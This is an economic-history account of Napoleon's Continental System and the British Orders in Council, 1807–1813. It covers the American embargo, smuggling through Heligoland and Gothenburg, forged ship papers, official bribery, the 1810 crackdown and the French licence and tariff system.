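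When Napoleon learned of the new British Orders, he furiously issued the second Milan decree on 17 December. Any ship that allowed a British warship to search it, called at a British port or paid a British duty lost its nationality and counted as English property. French privateers could capture it at sea, and officials could seize it in harbour. The same applied to any ship sailing to or from Britain, its colonies or any place its troops occupied. Napoleon said he would exempt countries that forced Britain to respect their flags.

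A merchant ship could hardly refuse a search by a frigate, so the decree exposed almost every neutral at sea to capture. Napoleon had come close to reviving the law of 1798, which had driven neutral captains away from France. From then on he maintained that there were no real neutrals, and he trusted his allies little more. On the day he signed the decree, he ordered Decrès to detain a Russian ship that had reached Morlaix, in Brittany. He reasoned that the ship was forfeit if it was really English, and that if it was really Russian, detaining it would stop the English from taking it.

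### A cargo of sugar for Amsterdam

American merchants now risked seizure by one side or the other whatever they did (O'Rourke 2006, *War and Welfare*). Suppose an American brig leaves Baltimore for Amsterdam early in December 1807 with 200 tons of brown sugar from Martinique, and nears the Channel in January 1808.

The ship's master first has to deal with the certificate of origin. Officials in Amsterdam expect one and may seize the sugar without it. But under the British Order of 11 November, carrying such a certificate makes the ship lawful prize once its owners have had time to hear of the rule.

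A British frigate then stops the brig. The brig sailed before news of the Orders reached America, so the frigate's captain only warns the master and sends him to a British port. If the master heads for Amsterdam anyway, the next British warship can capture the brig. If he gets past the British, the Dutch authorities can still seize it, because under the second Milan decree it became English property when he submitted to the first search.

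If an American captain bound for Amsterdam obeys the British orders, he puts into Plymouth, unloads 4,000 hundredweight of sugar and pays £2,000 in duty to send it on. The British navy will then let him through. But he has submitted to a search, called at a British port and paid a British duty, and under Napoleon's decrees any one of these is grounds for seizing his ship and cargo. He can instead sell the sugar in England, at the low prices the planters are complaining about, or take it home, where a new American law will stop him from leaving again.

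In the Bayonne decree of April 1808, Napoleon ordered the seizure of all American ships arriving in the ports of France, Holland, Italy and the Hanse towns (Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck), even those that had met no British ship. He argued that American law forbade American ships to sail abroad, so any ship claiming to be American must be English.

Many captains carried two sets of papers and showed whichever suited the officer who boarded. Obeying one side earned a ship little leniency from it. In 1808 a British cruiser examined an American brig, which then tried to escape into Bilbao, a port of Napoleon's ally Spain. The French still had the brig declared lawful prize because of the examination.

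The two sides posed unequal dangers to shipping. A large shipowner in Maryland sent out fifteen vessels between 1 September 1807 and late December, and three reached their destinations. The French and Spanish captured two, officials in Hamburg seized one, and the other nine ended up in England.

### Which states joined

The ports mattered more to Napoleon than the sea, and Hamburg and its sister towns were the most important. The British minister there estimated in 1807 that they had imported £10 million of British and colonial goods a year over the previous twelve years. Britain's total exports in 1807 were a little over £50 million. French troops entered Hamburg two days before Napoleon signed the Berlin Decree.

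The table follows Heckscher and O'Rourke. Few of these governments joined because they wanted to keep out British goods.

| State | When it joined | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdom of Italy | November 1806 | Napoleon was its king |
| Holland, Naples | Late 1806 | Napoleon's brothers ruled them |
| Spain | Late 1806 | Dependent ally of France; rebelled in May 1808 |
| Hamburg, Bremen, Lübeck | November 1806 | French occupation |
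| Confederation of the Rhine (German client states) | By the end of 1807 | Dependence on Napoleon, its protector |
| Prussia | July 1807 | Defeat, and the peace of Tilsit |
| Russia | Agreed in July 1807, if its attempt to mediate with Britain failed | Defeat at Friedland, and the peace of Tilsit |
| Denmark | Autumn 1807 | British bombardment of Copenhagen in September |
| Portugal | Late 1807 | French invasion; the royal family fled to Brazil |
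| Etruria | Late 1807 | French occupation |
| Austria | By the end of 1807 | Defeat in 1805 |
| Turkey | 1807 | Diplomatic undertaking to exclude British goods |
| Papal States | 1808 | French occupation of Rome |
| Sweden | January 1810 | Defeat by Russia, which had attacked at Napoleon's urging |

By the end of 1807 Sweden was the only European state still openly refusing to join. Britain's attack on Copenhagen had made Denmark the most willing member by turning its crown prince, soon to be King Frederick VI, into one of Napoleon's few sincere allies. Sweden's membership was largely a formality. The country declared war on Britain in November 1810, but the British admiral in the Baltic stayed on friendly terms with the Swedes throughout.

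### The American embargo

The United States never joined the Continental System, but on 22 December 1807 Congress passed the Embargo Act at President Thomas Jefferson's request. The act forbade ships in American ports to sail for foreign ones. Foreign ships could leave, but without taking on cargo. Jefferson wanted to keep American ships and sailors out of the hands of both Britain and France. He also hoped to make the two countries change their policies by depriving them of American cotton, grain and customers. Frankel (1982), in *The 1807–1809 Embargo Against Great Britain*, considers Britain the real target, because its navy was already preventing Americans from trading with France.

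Americans were very angry at Britain. In June a British warship had fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake* after the frigate's officers refused to let the British search it for deserters. The British then took four men off the frigate. The British navy also regularly forced sailors from American merchant ships into its service, claiming that they were British subjects.

Heckscher thought Americans disobeyed the embargo on a huge scale. Seven hundred sledges went back and forth between Vermont and Montreal. Captains put into Nova Scotia and the West Indies on the pretext of damage at sea and sold their flour to pay for repairs. Congress had unwisely allowed owners to send empty ships abroad to collect American property. About 590 ships left on that excuse, and most stayed away. By January 1809 Congress required security worth six times the value of the goods and let the president use the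 army and navy against smugglers.

Frankel tested how well the embargo worked by comparing prices, which smugglers could not falsify as they could customs records. In 1807, before the embargo, cotton cost 27.5 per cent more in Liverpool than in Charleston, South Carolina, and during the embargo's last two months, at the start of 1809, it cost 293.3 per cent more. If smuggling had been easy, traders would have bought cotton in Charleston and sold it in Liverpool until most of that gap disappeared. The gap persisted because few people could get cotton across or would risk trying.

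Liverpool's imports of American cotton fell from 143,756 bags in 1807 to 25,426 in 1808. A Charleston agent reported that people had broken the law every week since the winter began, but a few illegal cargoes would not make up for so large a fall. Much of the smuggling that Heckscher describes went overland or on short voyages rather than across the Atlantic. On trade with Europe, the price evidence is much stronger than the anecdotes.

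Irwin (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*. The tonnage of American ships entering British ports fell by 80 per cent in 1808. In the United States, the prices of the main exports fell by about 27 per cent in six months, and the prices of imports eventually rose by about a third. Irwin estimates that the embargo cost the country about 5 per cent of its national income. This was less than the roughly 13 per cent that exports and shipping had been bringing in, because some trade continued and American workshops replaced some of the imports.

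The embargo also hurt Britain. Frankel calculated the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, for a set of important goods. They worsened by 42 to 50 per cent for Britain and by about 32 per cent for the United States. O'Rourke cautions that the harm also depends on how much a country trades, so these figures do not show which country lost more overall. However, they make it hard to blame the embargo's failure on smuggling.

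Britain did not change the Orders in 1808, and George Canning, the foreign secretary, answered American protests with irony. The embargo stopped enough trade to hurt both countries. Federal customs revenue fell from $17 million to $7.7 million, and American opposition was strongest in New England, whose shipowners the embargo was supposed to protect. The American government gave way first, and Congress repealed the embargo in March 1809, after fourteen months.

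### From Non-Intercourse to war

The replacement, the Non-Intercourse Act of March 1809, banned trade only with Britain and France and allowed it to resume with whichever country stopped interfering with American ships. It was harder to enforce because once a ship could legally sail for Europe, nobody in America could be sure where it would land, and some captains went straight to Liverpool. For a few weeks the law seemed to have worked, because the British minister in Washington promised that his government would withdraw the Orders. He had exceeded his instructions, and the British government disowned the promise.

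In May 1810 Congress reopened trade with everyone and made Britain and France a new offer. If one withdrew its measures and the other did not follow within three months, the United States would stop trading with the one that held out. That spring Napoleon had ordered the sale of American ships seized in his ports since May 1809, perhaps a hundred of them. But he saw an opportunity in the offer, and in August his foreign minister told the Americans that the Berlin and Milan decrees would lapse on 1 November, on the understanding that either Britain would withdraw its Orders or the Americans would stand up to it. Napoleon had privately decided against repealing the decrees, and French officials went on detaining American ships that had broken them.

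President James Madison had already accepted the French statement as genuine and found it awkward to back down. In March 1811 Congress passed a Non-Importation Act that shut out British goods. The law worked well. British buyers could no longer pay for American cotton with goods, and by autumn Charleston had no buyers and so no cotton price to publish. Liverpool's imports of American cotton fell to 97,626 bags that year, half the 1810 figure.

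The British government asked for proof that Napoleon had repealed his decrees. In May 1812 the French produced a repeal dated 28 April 1811, which nobody outside their government had seen before. British ministers were baffled by it, but on 23 June they withdrew the Orders for American ships. They did so partly because of American pressure, but also because the opposition blamed the Orders for that year's hunger and riots, and the armies in Spain and Portugal needed American grain.

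The United States had declared war a few days earlier, over both trade and the seizure of sailors. News of the British concession did not reach Madison until 12 August, and he refused to end the war. By then Napoleon, who had finally manoeuvred the Americans into a war with Britain, was deep inside Russia.

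## How smugglers got British goods into Europe

British goods kept reaching European buyers, often through smugglers. Mollien, Napoleon's treasury minister, thought that 20,000 customs officers, whose posts everyone knew, guarded the frontier against more than 100,000 smugglers, though nobody had counted the smugglers. Smuggling had become an ordinary branch of commerce, with its own depots, commission rates and insurance.

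### Copenhagen and Heligoland, 1807

In the summer of 1807 Denmark was neutral and had a good fleet, which the National Army Museum puts at around 20 ships of the line (the largest class of warship), 17 frigates and many gunboats. France and Russia were pressing the Danish government to pledge these ships to Napoleon, who could then have tried to shut British merchants out of the Baltic. Without waiting for the outcome, British forces bombarded Copenhagen in early September and took the fleet. In the same weeks the British navy occupied Heligoland, a small Danish island off the mouths of the Elbe and the Weser.

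With the attack, British merchants lost Denmark as a useful neutral. Between 1803 and 1806, when the two rivers were closed, their goods had entered Germany through the small Danish-ruled ports of Tönning and Husum. They then went south through Holstein, a duchy of the Danish king, to Altona, a Danish town almost touching Hamburg. Now the Danish crown prince ordered his officials to seize all forbidden goods in Holstein.

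In exchange the British had a depot that French soldiers could not reach, and a way into the Baltic that no large Danish warship could block. The passage was still dangerous because, according to RootsWeb's *1808*, a naval history, the Danes kept "an immense number" of gunboats, which did most harm in the frequent calms. The gunboats carried heavy long guns, while the small brigs that usually escorted the convoys had only light, short-range ones.

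### From London to Frankfurt

Heligoland covers about 150 acres. In 1808 the British spent £500,000 there on a harbour, fortifications and warehouses, according to Johann Georg Rist, Denmark's representative in Hamburg. About 200 merchants and agents moved to the island, which people called Little London, and set up a chamber of commerce. Nearly 120 ships unloaded there between August and November. There was hardly any room to stand, and goods lay out in the rain.

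The merchants estimated the island's imports at £8 million a year, which is almost certainly too high. British customs recorded exports of only £5.4 million to the whole of northern Europe in 1808. The next year, while Napoleon was fighting Austria and the coast was badly guarded, recorded exports rose to £14.6 million.

Heckscher found it hard to establish the routes goods took once they were ashore, but contemporary accounts cover enough stages to reconstruct how a few tons of coffee might have travelled from London to Frankfurt in 1809 or 1810.

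Ships carried goods such as coffee to the island of Heligoland, where agents stored them until they heard that it was safe to land them. Small boats then took the goods to the mainland, through low islands and mudflats that patrols found hard to watch. In nineteen days of June 1809, 66 ships and 70 smaller boats landed goods worth several hundred thousand pounds this way. French reports from that year describe the guard on the Elbe and the Weser as a few unreliable Dutch soldiers and gendarmes under a drunken officer.

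In Holstein, smugglers obtained a false certificate of origin for the coffee. Local officials had issued these freely for years, and forged ones were easy to get. Carts then took the coffee to Altona, and from there it had to pass the French customs guard at the gates of Hamburg.

Bourrienne, Napoleon's envoy in Hamburg, told two stories about how people smuggled goods into the city. In one, carters hired to bring gravel for road repairs brought raw sugar under an inch of sand, until officials began to wonder why the road was never finished. In the other, the number of funerals in a suburb rose so sharply that customs men opened a hearse, where they found sugar, coffee and indigo. Bourrienne may have embellished these stories, and he was himself taking bribes from smugglers.

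Rist, a better witness, saw a less ingenious method in early 1811. Speculators paid poor people, mostly women and children, to walk through the gate with small loads. Women shook coffee beans into their stockings, boys filled their trousers with pepper, and others poured syrup into their boots. The customs officers could have stopped the trade but preferred to profit from it. They could take the load of every third or fourth carrier without disrupting it, and the organisers also bribed many officers. If an unfamiliar officer came on duty, the carriers formed a dense column and rushed the gate, letting a few heavily laden people at the front be caught. When parents on poor relief were asked how their children earned a living, they answered "he carries" or "she carries".

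Carriers delivered the coffee to a warehouse just inside the gate and collected their pay. Wagons then took the coffee south. The Prussian minister in Frankfurt reported at the start of 1810 that the town had never been so full of colonial goods, and its merchants were sending them on to northern Italy and southern France.

Manufactured goods needed more disguise because buyers could see where they came from. Louis Simond, a French-American who toured Britain in 1810 and 1811, saw broadcloth in Leeds bearing the mark of a firm in Sedan, in northern France. Exporters also copied the foreign maker's wrapping paper. At Cowes, on the Isle of Wight, smugglers reportedly sealed goods in watertight chests and sank them off the French coast under small buoys, for local people to haul up like fishing nets.

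### The smuggler's condition

A smuggler could make money as long as

price on the Continent > price in London + freight + bribes + insurance premium.

Insurers charged a premium to cover smuggled goods against seizure by customs officers, so the rate roughly indicates how well a frontier was guarded. In 1809 the rate was 6 or 8 per cent across the customs line that Napoleon had just drawn from Rees, on the Rhine, to Bremen, and about the same from Holstein into Hamburg. It was usually 30 per cent across the French frontier, though the leading insurers in Strasbourg charged 40 to 50 per cent.

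French consuls reported the price of cotton in many cities in June 1811, and Heckscher reprints their figures. A kilogram of Brazilian cotton cost 2.30 francs in London, 8.28 in Leipzig and at least 16 in Paris. The table applies the recorded premiums to those prices, assuming the insurer charged a percentage of what the cotton would sell for.

| Destination and premium | Selling price | London price | Premium | Left for freight, bribes and profit |
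|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 8 per cent | 8.28 | 2.30 | 0.66 | 5.32 |
| Leipzig, 50 per cent | 8.28 | 2.30 | 4.14 | 1.84 |
| Paris, 30 per cent | 16.00 | 2.30 | 4.80 | 8.90 |
| Paris, 50 per cent | 16.00 | 2.30 | 8.00 | 5.70 |

The sums are only illustrative, since the lower premiums date from 1809 and the quality of the cotton may have varied from place to place. But the margins are so wide that, at these prices, a merchant without insurance could buy ten bales in London, lose seven on the way to Leipzig, and still get back what he had paid for the cotton, though not his freight or bribes.

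Merchants sent goods wherever prices were higher, even when this reversed the usual trade route. In the autumn of 1807, after the French had tightened their watch on Hamburg, coffee cost 20 per cent more there than in Leipzig, so merchants carted it from Leipzig to Hamburg, the port that had always supplied Leipzig.

Stricter policing raised the smuggler's reward along with his risk. When guards seized more cargoes, insurers charged more and some smugglers gave up. Fewer goods arrived, so prices rose until the trade was worth the risk again for those who remained. If guards caught one load in four, the other three had to sell for a third more to bring in as much as all four would have.

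In late 1807 Brazilian cotton cost 5 to 5.5 francs a kilogram in London and a little over 8 in Paris, a difference of about 3 francs. By June 1811 the difference was nearly 14. Policing was one cause, but London prices had also more than halved as unsold goods piled up there, and since August 1810 the French government had admitted this cotton at a duty of 8 francs a kilogram. In 1811 the cotton cost almost exactly 8 francs more in Paris than in Leipzig, so the high Paris price may owe as much to the duty as to the danger of smuggling.

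Policing made smuggling riskier, which raised prices and reduced the quantity of goods people could afford to buy. In his calculations of January 1812, Napoleon assumed that sugar consumption in France and Italy had fallen to a third of its former level. He could make sugar a luxury, but to keep it out entirely he would have had to make smuggling so dangerous that nobody would pay the price smugglers needed to charge.

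### Gothenburg and the Baltic convoys

Heligoland served the North Sea coast, and British merchants used Gothenburg, on the west coast of Sweden, for the Baltic. In 1809 they built their own warehouses on an island opposite Gothenburg's harbour entrance. The port's exports of raw sugar rose from 2.9 million pounds in weight in 1808 to 14.5 million in 1810, and its exports of coffee rose from 1.3 million to 4.5 million. In September 1810 the governor, Axel Pontus von Rosen, counted 1,124 merchant ships and 19 British warships at anchor.

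Admiral Sir James Saumarez commanded the British fleet in the Baltic, whose warships escorted the merchant ships in convoy. *War, Naval Logistics and the British State* (Davey, 2009) shows how the fleet could stay there for months at a time. British officials had become much better at sending out food, and the Swedes sold the fleet more, even after Britain and Sweden were nominally at war. Both sides had to hide the sales from French spies.

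Davey quotes an officer's description of a homeward convoy of a thousand ships anchored in the Great Belt, between the Danish islands, on 14 October 1810. Napoleon had sent Marshal Bernadotte to Hamburg three years earlier to keep British goods out. The Swedes had just elected the French general heir to their throne, and he had to ask Saumarez to let his yacht cross.

The goods went on from Gothenburg to Königsberg, Stettin, Riga and the other ports on the southern and eastern Baltic. Jewish traders from eastern Europe, who used to buy British manufactures at the Leipzig fair, began going straight to Königsberg and Riga. Much of the merchandise also went south. Leipzig held colonial goods worth an estimated 65.5 million francs at the autumn fair of 1810, and every cellar in the town was full.

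That autumn Napoleon thought he could do the Baltic trade serious damage. Bad weather had held up about 600 merchant ships at Gothenburg, and they entered the Baltic late in the season, sailing under various neutral flags with British cargoes worth £8 million or £9 million. He urged every government on the Baltic to confiscate them. Prussia agreed, and Mecklenburg sent the ships away. Tsar Alexander of Russia refused to seize every ship that claimed to be neutral, and the quarrel helped to end his alliance with Napoleon. British merchants later said they had lost 140 cargoes in Russia, worth £1.5 million. Heckscher considers this much too high, but even on the merchants' figures, most of the cargoes escaped.

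The Swedes made one large seizure, apparently by mistake. In the spring of 1811 officials at Karlshamn detained more than a hundred ships that they took to be Danish and Prussian. When the cargoes, worth about £500,000, turned out to be British, the government had them declared Swedish and returned them to their owners through a sham sale.

### The trade in forged papers

To enter a Baltic or Dutch port openly, a ship needed documents showing that it had not come from Britain. On 3 March 1812, Henry Brougham, a lawyer and opposition politician, told the House of Commons how merchants obtained them.

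A ship from London might have, besides its genuine papers, a forged set showing that it had sailed from Rotterdam, with a clearance in a good imitation of the local customs officer's handwriting. Forgers also imitated ministers' signatures when a document needed one, and Brougham had recently seen a forgery of Napoleon's signature. They copied the seals and matched the wax. They even wrote letters from an imaginary Rotterdam merchant to the shipowner, with private anecdotes and local news, in case an official read them.

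At the port of arrival, the captain and crew had to swear that all of this was true. Officials asked them which way the wind had been blowing when they left Rotterdam and where they had taken on a pilot, so the crew needed to agree on their answers beforehand.

British warships would normally have seized a ship with such papers, so the government's licences ordered captains to let the ship pass whatever its documents said about its destination or the cargo's owner. Brougham said that ministers were signing this clause 18,000 times a year. He called the system one that "begins with forgery, is continued by perjury, and ends in enormous frauds".

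He finished with a circular that a Liverpool firm had sent to an American merchant. The partners announced that they had set up in the town "for the sole purpose of making simulated papers". They owned originals to copy from, one of them had two years' experience and knew the necessary languages, and their contacts would tell them whenever a foreign customs house changed its signatures. They listed about twenty ports for which they could supply documents and named a satisfied customer.

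Brougham wanted the government to withdraw the Orders in Council, so he had a motive to make the trade sound shocking. But the government itself had written the clause he read out, and ministers defended the licences as necessary.

### Why officials let the goods through

Bribes were one of the smuggler's costs, and the margins on cotton and sugar left plenty of money to pay them. They were also a familiar part of an official's income. "Everybody takes bribes," Napoleon wrote to one of his marshals in 1810. In Bremen, the payments that French commandants and consuls demanded had fixed rates and their own names.

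Enforcement was worst at Hamburg in 1807. Marshal Brune, who commanded there, kept the customs officers away and let ships sail up the Elbe past the inspection post with a single guard aboard, usually an ignorant seaman. The French consul, Lachevardière, was supposed to inspect the cargoes himself. Instead he left the job to a Hamburg broker, who stood to gain from passing them, and then signed certificates that the goods were not English. In the five and a half months to the start of August, 1,475 ships arrived unhindered, carrying an estimated 590,000 tons of cargo. Some of it was coal, which almost certainly came from Britain. A French investigator found English goods on sale as openly as in London and could not find a single case in which goods had been seized.

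Napoleon dismissed Brune that July, but Lachevardière and Bourrienne stayed on for years. Bourrienne bought English cloth and leather to make the uniforms he needed for Napoleon's army. Napoleon calculated that Bourrienne had made seven or eight million francs in Hamburg. At Königsberg the consul, Clérembault, released fourteen of the British ships that Napoleon had been pursuing around the Baltic in 1810, and reportedly received 800,000 francs for it.

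Napoleon demanded a share of what these men had taken. At New Year 1811 he ordered Clérembault to hand over everything he had received, Bourrienne to pay two million francs and Lachevardière half a million. Most of the money was to build a residence for the foreign minister, "a really handsome palace which will cost me nothing". Clérembault had already sent him 500,000 francs unasked. Officials who knew that the emperor might settle for a share had little reason to stop taking money.

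The rulers of allied and satellite states had other motives. Their subjects wanted coffee and sugar, their ports depended on trade, and the rulers gained little from a French victory over Britain. Napoleon's brother Louis told him in March 1809 that Holland was "physically unable to endure the closing of the ports" while France also kept its land frontier shut. British cloth was on display in shop windows in Leyden. When a French marshal complained about Dutch smuggling, Louis replied that smuggling went on wherever there was a coast, even in France.

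In Sweden, von Rosen once confiscated ten oxen on their way to the British fleet, but he warned Saumarez first so that he wouldn't be annoyed. He begged his government to report the seizure in the newspapers so that he would look zealous for once.

The Prussian government itself smuggled goods. During the winter of 1811–12 one of its officials, von Heydebreck, was importing forbidden colonial goods for the state while the chief minister, Hardenberg, wrote to him demanding a strict inquiry into smuggling. The government also undermined the new duties on colonial goods. It let importers pay with government bonds at face value when the bonds were worth less than 60 per cent of that, which cut the duty by more than two-fifths. It then issued certificates that allowed the goods into other German states.

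These governments were less tolerant of British manufactures. Many had their own textile makers to protect and were happy to see British cloth kept out, whereas goods that could not be grown in Europe did not compete with local producers.

### The crackdown of 1810

Until 1810, seized goods usually still reached the market, because French officials sold them back to the merchants they had taken them from or auctioned them. In 1806 Hamburg had to pay 17 million francs to keep its British stocks, and Leipzig bought back goods valued at 9.15 million francs for 6 million. The loss fell mostly on Napoleon's own subjects and allies, because British and colonial goods were so much in demand that exporters could nearly always insist on cash. Napoleon wrongly believed that British exporters bore the loss, since he thought continental merchants bought on credit and would not pay for goods they had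 lost.

The Fontainebleau decree of 18 October 1810 was his attempt to deal with this. It had three main parts:

- Officials were to burn or otherwise destroy British manufactures in public. They would still auction smuggled colonial goods.
- Organisers of smuggling in manufactures faced ten years' penal servitude and branding. For colonial goods the maximum was four years.
- Special customs courts would try the cases.

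The decree's drafters understood the business. They distinguished between its entrepreneurs, insurers, shareholders, managers and ordinary carriers, and allowed lighter sentences for the carriers.

In one fortnight in 1812, the presiding judge of Hamburg's customs court passed 120 sentences of six months' imprisonment. The prison overflowed, and officials sent a hundred inmates to the galleys at Antwerp. More than a fifth of the prisoners in Bremen's prisons died. The courts also had people executed, although the decree did not authorise it. Bourrienne claimed that a father was nearly shot over one small sugar loaf while Napoleon was signing permits to import sugar in bulk.

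Napoleon had already begun to move troops to the coast. One army corps lined it from Boulogne to Emden. East of Emden he posted Marshal Davout's corps, perhaps the best in the army, with sixty infantry battalions, eighty guns, cavalry and a flotilla of gunboats. In September 1810 Napoleon ordered the two divisions on the German North Sea coast to do nothing but stop smuggling. Davout was one of the very few senior officers who really tried to enforce the blockade. The people of Hamburg, who had got on tolerably well with corrupt officers, called him Marshal *Wuth*, or Fury.

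The most dramatic raid was on Frankfurt, which was nominally a sovereign state. On 17 and 18 October two French regiments marched in without telling its grand duke, occupied the gates and put artillery in the main square while customs officers searched the warehouses. The raid brought the French treasury about nine million francs, mostly in duties on colonial goods.

In the following months, bonfires of British cloth burned in hundreds of towns, with military music playing and local dignitaries watching. The fires destroyed less than they appeared to. In Frankfurt, owners could bribe inspectors to declare their goods Swiss or Saxon by leaving rolls of gold coins in a particular drawer. The inspectors reported burning goods worth 1.2 million francs, but they burned only about 200,000 francs' worth. During a second search in 1811, one firm had a warehouse full of British goods, yet officials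 burned only the cottons of a Jewish merchant named Cassella, whom they had chosen as a scapegoat. The mayor wrote that the cloth looked like a lot once it was spread out, and that he wanted to avoid trouble with France without ruining his own people.

The recorded values of goods burned around Hamburg and Bremen total about 4.5 million francs, or roughly £180,000. This was little more than 1 per cent of Britain's exports to northern Europe in 1809. Many other burnings went unrecorded, and officials had reason to exaggerate those they did record.

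The soldiers probably did more than the fires to stop smuggling. From the summer of 1811, British goods practically stopped reaching the Leipzig fairs, and colonial goods fell to a small fraction of their earlier supply. The Saxon government helped because Saxony's cotton industry was doing well without British competition. Britain's exports fell sharply that year, partly because the North Sea coast was closed. For the first time since the Berlin Decree, the blockade was working across a large part of Germany.

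### The long way round

Bacher, Napoleon's envoy to the German states, had predicted the next change in smuggling routes. On 2 October 1810, two weeks before the Fontainebleau decree, he reported that merchants expected the Danube to replace the Rhine as the route for British goods into Germany. He thought closing the north-west coast would ruin Holland and northern Germany, and that the profits would go to Austria.

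Goods now reached Vienna from two directions. In the north, they landed at Prussian and Russian ports in the Baltic and travelled overland to the Austrian border town of Brody, skirting the Grand Duchy of Warsaw, which Napoleon controlled. In the south, the Mediterranean was open to British ships, and merchants used Malta, which Britain had held since 1800, as a depot, much as they used Heligoland in the North Sea. Some goods went through the Black Sea to Odessa and on to Brody. Others landed at Salonika, in the Ottoman Empire. From there, armed bands took sugar through Serbia, Bosnia and Hungary to Vienna, packed in boxes of up to 200 kilograms for horses and donkeys to carry.

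There are no good figures for this traffic, but in 1811, when British exports to northern Europe collapsed, those to the Mediterranean hardly suffered. Vienna took over much of the business that Leipzig had lost. Goods went west from there through Bavaria, which let colonial produce cross duty-free and allowed British manufactures through as well. The goods reached southern Germany and Switzerland, and smugglers took some on into France.

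The detours were slow and very expensive. Silk going the other way, from Bergamo in northern Italy to England, took a year by way of Smyrna, in Turkey, and one consignment sent through Archangel, in the Russian Arctic, took two. By forcing up the cost of freight, Napoleon had made British goods scarcer and more expensive. But the trade had moved to places where he had no customs officers, and he could not police it there without controlling Austria, Russia and the Ottoman Empire as well.

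Napoleon could not keep the coast closed for long. In March 1812 he withdrew Davout and his corps for the invasion of Russia, and Davout was the only commander determined to stop the smuggling there. In February 1813, after the retreat from Moscow, a crowd of smugglers in Hamburg threw the French customs officers into the dry canals and wrecked their posts, and within hours forbidden goods were pouring in.

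## How both governments licensed trade with the enemy

Smuggling deprived Napoleon of revenue as well as control. Merchants had paid duty to his treasury on legal imports, but smugglers paid insurers, carriers and bribed officials instead. In 1810 he set out to collect that money himself by taxing colonial goods he had banned and selling licences to import them. The British government was already issuing thousands of licences a year for trade with his empire. Ships now sailed between the two enemies with the permission of both, although Napoleon's decrees and the British Orders in Council remained in force.

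### Why Napoleon began to sell exemptions

French customs receipts fell from 60.6 million francs in 1807 to 18.6 million in 1808 and 11.6 million in 1809, according to Heckscher. The second Milan decree and the American embargo had driven neutral ships away. Napoleon would not borrow openly, so the loss of revenue mattered greatly to him.

British ministers also noticed the fall in French receipts. Lord Bathurst told the House of Lords on 28 February 1812 that they had dropped from 70 million to 16 million, and he credited the Orders in Council (Hansard). His figures, taken from the French official newspaper, differ from Heckscher's but show about as steep a fall.

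Foreign ships fell from 43 per cent of arrivals at Bordeaux in 1807 to 2 per cent in 1808, and hardly any French ships sailed abroad. Marzagalli (1996), in *Port Cities in the French Wars*, attributes Napoleon's concern about the idle ports to his regime's reliance on local notables, most of whom, in a port, were merchants. He began granting merchants licences in the spring of 1808, but all the trade under licence before August 1810 was worth only about 20 million francs.

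French producers had unsold wine, brandy and silk. In good years they also had surplus grain, which Napoleon was already letting farmers sell to Britain. Mills and shipyards were short of materials. Bathurst said French cotton manufacturers could get only coarse Turkish cotton. He had reason to exaggerate, but some of Napoleon's licences did limit a ship's return cargo to shipbuilding materials and precious metals.

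Collin de Sussy, who ran the customs, and Montalivet, the future interior minister, proposed that the state compete with smugglers by admitting forbidden goods at a duty equal to the cost of smuggling them. They reasoned that no more goods would enter than before, and that the treasury would collect the money that had gone to smugglers.

### The licence decree

Napoleon began with a law of 12 January 1810 that let in most forbidden goods at a duty of 40 per cent if a French warship or privateer had captured them. The customs department then told its officers not to be strict about whether a capture had really taken place.

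The Saint-Cloud decree of 25 July went much further, barring any ship from leaving France for a foreign port from 1 August without a licence signed by Napoleon himself. The official reasoning was that no ship could make such a voyage without calling at a British port or submitting to a British search, and under the second Milan decree either one made it liable to confiscation. Napoleon's decrees had made his merchants' trade impossible, and he now sold them exemptions. "For those vessels the Berlin and Milan decrees are null and void," he wrote to his stepson Eugène, who governed Italy for him. He even made it a point of honour that French ships should get into London under neutral flags.

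The auction house Aguttes, in *Napoléon Ier (1769-1821)*, describes a licence that Napoleon signed on 10 April 1813. It is a partly printed form on two large pages. Three ministers and the director general of customs countersigned it, and a trading house stood guarantor for the voyage.

Napoleon's early licences cost 600 or 800 francs. Later, 800 francs plus 30 francs per ton of wheat seemed cheap for a cargo from Hamburg or Bremen. A licence to import colonial goods from England cost as much as 6,000 francs, or about £240. Napoleon gave nearly all the licences to French ships, which angered his allies, and he favoured the old French ports over those he had annexed. Marzagalli found that Bordeaux received 620 permits for trade with the United States, while Hamburg received five and Livorno, in Tuscany, received one.

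### The Trianon tariff

On 5 August 1810, eleven days after the licence decree, Napoleon signed a new tariff on colonial goods at the Trianon palace. The table gives some of the duties in francs per 100 kilograms, taken from Heckscher and the decree's text in e-archiv.li's *Dekret von Kaiser Napoleon betr. Verzollung von Kolonialwaren*.

| Goods | Earlier duty | Trianon tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian cotton | 60 (1806) | 800 |
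| Coffee | 150 (1806) | 400 |
| Cocoa | 200 (1806) | 1,000 |
| Cloves | 3 (1806) | 600 |
| Indigo | 15 (1803) | 900 |

As recently as 1804, the duty on cotton had been one franc. The new rates depended on how much a product relied on British shipping. The duty on Turkish cotton was 400 francs if it came by sea and 200 if it came overland through the customs posts on the Rhine, while cotton from Naples kept its old rate. False declarations were punished by confiscation, and an officer who suspected one sent samples to Paris, where government experts examined them together with two manufacturers or merchants.

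Napoleon also pressed his allies and satellites to adopt the tariff, so that merchants could not find a lower duty elsewhere. Even the prince of Liechtenstein introduced it that October. French troops could inspect any stock of colonial goods within four days' journey of the French frontier. Owners who lacked cash could pay the duty with promissory notes or part of the goods.

Whether the duty matched the cost of smuggling depended on the insurance premium a smuggler paid. At the Paris prices of June 1811, the duty came to about half of what Brazilian cotton sold for. A merchant who used the most expensive insurers in Strasbourg saved little or nothing by avoiding it, but at the more usual premium smuggling was still much cheaper. The tariff could draw trade away from smugglers only if the government also made smuggling more dangerous, which the Fontainebleau decree and Marshal Davout's troops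 did two months after the tariff was introduced.

Heckscher puts customs revenue at 105.9 million francs from the start of the tariff to the end of 1811, against 11.6 million in the whole of 1809. But over seventeen months that comes to about 75 million a year, only a quarter more than in 1807, and by 1811 Napoleon had added Holland and the German North Sea coast to his empire.

Some of the revenue was a one-time gain from the enormous stocks that merchants had built up in Holstein, outside Napoleon's customs frontier. He offered to let these goods into Hamburg for a limited time at the Trianon rates, and had the Danish government charge the same duties in Holstein so that owners gained nothing by waiting. Half the peasants left their fields to drive carts. Hundreds of loads stood all night outside the gates of Hamburg, and spilt cotton lay on the fields like snow. By the spring of 1811 the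 clearance had brought the French treasury 42.5 million francs, almost half of it in goods.

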